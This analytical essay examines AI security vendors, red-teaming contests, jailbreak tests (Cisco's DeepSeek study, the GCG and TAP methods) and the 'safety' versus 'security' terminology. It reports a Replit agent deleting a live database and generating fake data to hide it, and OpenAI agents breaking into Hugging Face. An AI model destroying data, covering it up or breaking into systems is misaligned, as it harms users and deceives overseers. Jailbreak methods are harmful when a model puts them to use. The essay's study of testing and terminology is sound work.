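The best argument that the labs need vendors is that a lab would struggle to assemble such a varied crowd of attackers itself. Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 drew 4,508 people, of whom 1,179 broke at least one model. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its prototype classifier, and 183 took part. The two efforts tested different things, and a larger crowd isn't necessarily more skilled. Kahn reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. He also reports that fewer people can now do the work, because attacking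 an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan, he says, has added beginners' challenges and invites the best performers to join real testing projects. A lab that needed attackers for only a few weeks before each release might not bother to train them this way.

Gray Swan has paid out little more than $1 million over 19 contests. A lab could easily afford that, but its competitors would be unlikely to let it run a contest that grades their models. Gray Swan can get several labs to take part at once, and a company that sees its model near the bottom of a public ranking has a reason to improve it. FAR.AI's leaderboard could have the same effect.

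The vendors have probably made the labs' testing broader and faster, especially for hijacked agents, and have done less for weapons filters. This judgment is uncertain because so much of the work is confidential. Gray Swan runs private contests for labs, sometimes on models without guardrails, and the participants sign nondisclosure agreements. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* studies how companies respond to outside tests, but it relies on public evidence, which depends heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. A vendor such as Haize Labs or Lakera might have found a critical flaw in a lab's weapons filter without the public ever hearing of it. A lab might also have paid for a test, named the vendor in its safety report and changed nothing.

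## How vendors' use of the word safety affects customers, funders and the field

Security vendors could also affect catastrophic risk by changing what people believe. A company might think the "AI safety" product it bought covers dangers that it doesn't, or a donor might think plenty of people already work on preventing catastrophes. How likely these mistakes are depends on what people take "AI safety" to mean, and the meaning has changed several times.

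### How the term changed

According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), people who worried about AI safety in the mid-2000s mostly had in mind a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. They wanted to protect humanity from the system, whereas computer security protects a system from attackers.

According to David Krueger's *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), researchers concerned about extinction adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. Krueger, who has long been one of them, thinks they included ordinary problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, to look more legitimate. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper about accidents in machine learning. That paper treated protection against attackers as a separate but closely related field.

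The broader meaning caught on, and the people who had promoted it needed a new name for their original concern. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, a fellow founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, described his own field as AI safety but not as "AI existential safety". Krueger says people had popularized the longer phrase to fight this dilution. He thinks "AI safety" is now often shorthand for existential safety again, although it also covers a larger set of concerns.

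He also says that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry tied the term to "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Some organizations responded by calling their work "AI security" instead.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute's work wouldn't change, but also that it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would study how criminals and hostile states could use AI for biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Ten days later, a minister told Parliament that risks might also come from "the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), so the new name didn't rule out work on misalignment. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of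 the AI industry, saw the change as a turn toward military and national security uses of AI.

### What vendors mean by it

Promptfoo's *AI Safety vs AI Security in LLM Applications*, written before OpenAI agreed to buy the company, says safety protects "people and reputations" and security protects "systems, data, and money". Its examples of safety failures are biased decisions, misinformation and toxic content. The founder of CloudsineAI, which sells an AI firewall, similarly said at a security conference that LLM firewalls also serve AI safety because they prevent made-up, biased and toxic output (Computer Weekly, *Are LLM firewalls the future of AI security?*, 2025). Cisco doesn't distinguish between the two words, and recommends guardrails that provide "consistent, reliable safety and security protections across AI applications".

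Lin and colleagues propose that AI safety means avoiding harm that nobody intended, and AI security means withstanding deliberate attacks. They compare the difference to two ways of protecting a message. A simple checksum, a number calculated from the message, reveals whether noise on the line has garbled it. But an attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum, so protection against attackers requires a secret key.

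Promptfoo gives nearly the same rule, but its examples don't always follow it.

| Case | Lin and colleagues' definition | Promptfoo's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives biased answers | Safety | Safety |
| A user jailbreaks a model to learn how to make napalm | Security | Safety |
| Hidden text makes an assistant leak passwords | Security | Security |
| An agent deletes a company's database with no attacker involved | Safety | Security |

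In the last case, a customer of the software company Replit reported that the company's agent had deleted his live database and then generated fake data that hid the deletion. Replit apologized and said the data was recoverable. Of the examples on Promptfoo's page, this one most resembles misalignment because nobody had attacked the agent, but Promptfoo discusses it as an agent security problem.

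Neither definition mentions the size of the harm. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, a medical chatbot's bad advice and human extinction would both be safety failures, so a vendor can correctly call its toxicity filter a safety product. The British institute classes its study of biological weapons as security work. A customer therefore can't tell from the word "safety" or "security" whether a product has anything to do with catastrophes.

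The ambiguity can also affect laws. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, imagine academics who call for AI safety rules and assume that these will cover attacks. Policymakers who are used to treating safety and security separately, as nuclear treaties do, might then write rules that cover only accidents. Qi and colleagues want anyone managing AI risk to name both safety and security explicitly as goals, though they don't ask everyone to adopt the same definitions.

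### A complaint from safety engineers

AI safety researchers who object to the vendors' usage face a similar objection themselves. Safety engineering, which aims to stop reactors, aircraft and other machines from hurting people, is much older than AI safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI labs and AI safety organizations of taking over safety engineering's terms and stripping them of meaning.

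In safety engineering, society first decides how much risk to accept. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that nuclear power should pose no more risk than routine living, or about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system stays within the limit in a particular setting.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that Google DeepMind uses "safety case" for something that produces a safety target, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target already set. They also object to how "red teaming" is used in AI. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organization notices and responds. In AI, the term has come to mean trying to get harmful output from a model, which is what most attack-testing products do.

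By this standard, vendors have one advantage over the labs. The kitchenware shop's refund assistant is a particular system in a particular setting, so somebody could write a proper safety case for it. The shop would first have to decide how often it can tolerate a wrong refund. It would then need evidence about its own assistant, because a detection rate measured on a fixed list of attacks wouldn't be enough.

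The critique is less convincing about misalignment. Khlaaf and Myers West treat concerns about autonomous AI as speculative, but they were writing in April 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They rightly note that nobody can yet compare the chance of losing control of an AI with an agreed limit, but this doesn't make the chance small.

### Do buyers overestimate their protection?

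Suppose the electricity company from the earlier example installs a guardrail that blocks insults and leaked passwords. The board asks whether the agent running the grid is safe, and the head of security answers that the company has installed an AI safety product. Reassured, the board lets the agent control more of the grid. The guardrail has then increased the risk of a catastrophe, even if it works as the vendor promised.

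A similar mistake would hardly matter at the kitchenware shop. If the owner wrongly believes that the filter catches questions about nerve agents, the shop's behavior hardly changes, because it wouldn't have taken any other precautions against them. False assurance is most dangerous where people would otherwise have been more careful with a powerful system.

Khlaaf and Myers West make this argument about the military. When a developer uses familiar terms like "safety case", officials who manage risk may think the system meets established standards and approve it when it has only "a veneer of safety". They also reproduce a scale that engineers use for safety functions. At the lowest of its four levels, the function works between 90% and 99% of the time it's needed, which cuts the risk by a factor of 10 to 100. At the highest level, it fails less than once in every 10,000 times it's needed.

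A filter that catches 95% of dangerous requests cuts the number that get through by a factor of 20, which would put it at the lowest level for safety equipment, even before allowing for attackers who keep trying. A buyer used to safety equipment in power stations might expect much more from a product with "safety" in its name.

Buyers could also judge a product by the wrong test. Microsoft's filter did well on sexual prompts in BELLS-O but missed nearly all the requests for help with cyberattacks, so a company that tested it on sexual content would greatly overestimate the protection it offers. Protection can also weaken after the purchase. Laurence Liew of AI Singapore, a national AI program, told the same conference panel that his young engineers install guardrails but are often too busy with other coding to update them.

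This shows how buyers could be wrong, but not how often they are. Promptfoo warns of "safe-sounding releases" that attackers can still exploit, but it gives no data on how common they are, and it profits when companies worry about them. Harriet Farlow's experience suggests that many buyers think mainly about privacy, compliance and reputation. Buyers who have never considered catastrophic risks such as epidemics can't have a false sense of security about them.

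Qi and colleagues partly defend the filters. The filters reduce accidental harm, though critics sometimes dismiss them as useless because attackers can get past them. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without an attacker, which would help buyers form accurate expectations. A vendor could put both numbers on its sales page.

None of these critics cites a survey of how the word "safety" changes what buyers believe, and it's unclear whether one exists. A researcher could easily run one by showing security managers the same description of a product, calling the product "AI safety" for half of them and "AI security" for the others. Each manager would estimate what share of weapons requests the product catches, and the researcher would compare the estimates with independent test results.

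### Who counts as working on AI safety

If people count vendors' staff and funding as part of the AI safety field, donors and governments may think the field needs less help than it does. How much this matters depends on who is counting and why.

An unofficial count from September 2025 listed about 645 people working on technical AI safety. It included four companies under AI security, with three people each at Gray Swan, Lakera and Virtue AI, and six at Realm Labs. Removing those 15 people lowers the total by only 2.3%. But Lakera presumably employs more than three people. If each of the four companies had 50 employees and the count included them all, the total would rise to 830, and the four companies would make up 24% of it.

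The count probably had larger errors unrelated to vendors. One academic objected that it missed many university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to an organization labeled as safety-focused. If so, the field was larger than the count suggested, even excluding vendors.

*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes similar problems in a more ambitious attempt to estimate every organization's staff and spending. The work was for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and had not yet published the results when the notes appeared. One investor held senior positions at four organizations, so adding up their staff could count him four times. Vendors are also only one of many borderline cases. An incubator for young researchers spent an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort on AI. The person doing the count thought of AI safety mainly as preventing extinction, and was surprised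 to find a group that collects stories of people who developed psychosis after using chatbots.

Maps of the field can also mislead, because they give a small organization as much space as a large one. *Map of AI Safety v2*, from AISafety.com, sorts its entries into 16 categories, including blogs, podcasts and funders. It lists Gray Swan, and it also lists OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek as companies that make AI more capable. The map is useful for finding organizations, but someone who counted its entries would learn little about how much work goes into preventing catastrophes.

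Commercial maps include many more vendors. New Market Pitch's map has separate categories for security platforms, guardrails, agent security and attack testing. It lists Lakera, Noma Security, WitnessAI and Pangea in two categories each, so adding up the category totals would count them twice.

Enterprise security vendors make almost no difference to AI safety funding totals. NeuronFeed's *Best AI Safety Tools* (2026) lists 22 "AI safety" startups that have raised $136.9 billion in total. More than $70 billion of this went to two companies, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, a lab that wants to build a superhuman AI. A guardrail startup that had raised $100 million would account for less than 0.1% of the total. The $136.9 billion greatly overstates the money for preventing disasters, mainly because frontier labs spend so much on making their models more capable.

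Definitions can also affect which research gets funded. Qi and colleagues report that the US National Science Foundation excluded research on defending AI systems against adversaries from a grant program on safe learning systems. A separate military research program funded work on such defenses. A funder that defines its purpose this clearly has little reason to care how vendors describe themselves. A donor who relies on published totals of safety funding is easier to mislead, but there seems to be no documented case of a donor giving less because of the vendors.

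### Cisco's test of DeepSeek

The public mostly hears about security vendors when one of them publishes an alarming test. In January 2025, Cisco tested R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had just impressed the AI industry with its low reported cost. Researchers from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco had bought, ran the test with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They randomly picked 50 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public collection. Software then searched for a wording of each request that would get the model to comply, and found one for all 50 at a total cost of less than $50.

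Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 model "failed every single test". Gizmodo's headline was *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*, and its article called R1 the least secure mainstream model tested this way.

These reports give Cisco's main result correctly but make it seem more informative than it was. HarmBench covers chemical weapons and cybercrime, but also harassment, misinformation and copyright violations. In the overall score, a copyright violation by R1 counts as much as help with a chemical weapon. The test also measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers would have worked.

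According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, the attacks also succeeded against OpenAI's o1 model 26% of the time, and against the other four models between 36% and 96% of the time. The test used 50 requests, so a 96% success rate means that the attacks failed on two of them. A different random sample could easily have reversed the order of DeepSeek and the next-worst model, but the gap between DeepSeek and o1 is far too large for chance to explain.

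Comments under Cisco's article show how readers can misunderstand such a test. One commenter assumed that hackers had probably already exploited the data of people who switched to DeepSeek, but the test didn't examine data security. Using "safety" and "security" interchangeably invites this mistake. Another commenter pointed out that Cisco's own chart showed two American models doing little better. These few comments can't show what the public believed.

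Cisco concluded that businesses need third-party guardrails, which it sells. It also said its test method was similar to the one in its product AI Defense. But its article doesn't report testing a guardrail on the 50 requests. The advice also wouldn't affect people who run R1 themselves without a guardrail.

Still, the public benefited from learning that a popular open-weight model put up so little resistance. Cisco explained how it chose and scored the requests, and other journalists could have reported the rival models' results, as SecurityWeek did. A separate result for weapons requests would have been more useful than a general safety grade.

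### A way to measure safetywashing

Cisco's test raises the question of whether resistance to jailbreaks should count as a measure of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to check whether a "safety" test of this kind mostly measures how capable a model is. If it does, a company could train a larger model, get a higher score and advertise the result as progress on safety.

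They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that best separated the models. This sum is a model's capabilities score, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the original scores.

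Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and again by their results on a safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models differed only in the order of the bottom two, it would be 90%. Ren and colleagues consider a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

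Their results for adversarial robustness, with higher scores meaning greater resistance to attack, differed sharply between older and newer tests.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI, questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE, language tasks with typos and altered words | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++, a version with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| GCG, automated jailbreaks that add text to a request | −28.4% |
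| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| TAP, jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −42.8% |

Models improve on the older tests mainly by becoming more capable. On the jailbreak tests, the more capable models tended to do slightly worse. Ren and colleagues also found that more capable models knew much more about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. So developers in 2024 couldn't expect general progress to make their models resist jailbreaks, even as the information a jailbreak could release became more dangerous.

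This is good evidence against calling all the vendors' work safetywashing, because resistance to jailbreaks was a separate problem that somebody had to work on. Security companies also have close ties to two of the three jailbreak tests. Robust Intelligence, whose staff later tested DeepSeek, helped create TAP, and some of Gray Swan's founders helped create GCG.

The models are now old, and developers have changed how they train for robustness. But FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard fits the same pattern. Leading models still differed widely in how well they resisted attacks, probably because some developers had put more work into their defenses.

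A low correlation shows only that a test measures something other than general ability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the test is good. They also define safetywashing more narrowly than many critics of the vendors do. For them, it means presenting work as safety research when it doesn't improve safety more than it improves other properties. A filter for rude language doesn't meet that definition, because it doesn't make the model any more capable. It could still be safetywashing in the broader sense if the vendor implied that it reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

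The narrower charge applies better to model providers. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind reported a bias test as a safety measure, although the test had a 76.8% correlation with capability and its creators hadn't intended it to measure safety. They also describe researchers who present ordinary work as safety research to win grants, and work that people accept as safety research because a well-known safety team did it. All of these practices can occur without companies that sell guardrails.

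### Whether reassurance speeds up AI

The remaining worry is that the products will succeed in making people trust AI, and so speed up its adoption. Like Geoff Ralston, the UK government counts faster adoption as a benefit. It relaunched its institute partly to raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy". People who think companies are developing AI too fast see faster adoption as a harm, because it brings AI companies more revenue, which they can spend on training stronger models before anyone knows how to control them.

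Suppose a model provider's revenue doubles every year, and guardrails raise it by 2% by persuading more cautious businesses to buy AI. The provider would then reach any given revenue about ten days sooner. With a 10% increase, it would get there about 50 days sooner. These percentages are invented, and neither Ralston nor the UK government measures the real ones. But even 50 days is modest, and extra revenue doesn't turn directly into a more capable model.

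The effect could be larger for agents. Many companies might refuse to let an agent handle money or change software without some control over what it does, so a product that provides this control could open up a big market. It would also limit the damage a hijacked or misbehaving agent could do. Its overall effect on risk would depend on how well it works and how much more freedom the company gives the agent because of it.

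The worst combination is a product that speeds up deployment without doing much to prevent harm. Khlaaf and Myers West describe this in military AI, where safety terms help get unreliable systems approved for use. Some extra AI adoption may be acceptable if the product is a permission control that really limits an agent, but not if it is a weak filter that only reassures its buyer.

Dropping the word "safety" wouldn't solve this problem. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US vice president, JD Vance, as saying that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Buyers who agree with Vance may find "AI security" more reassuring than "AI safety". The British government used the name "AI security" when it promised to increase confidence in AI.
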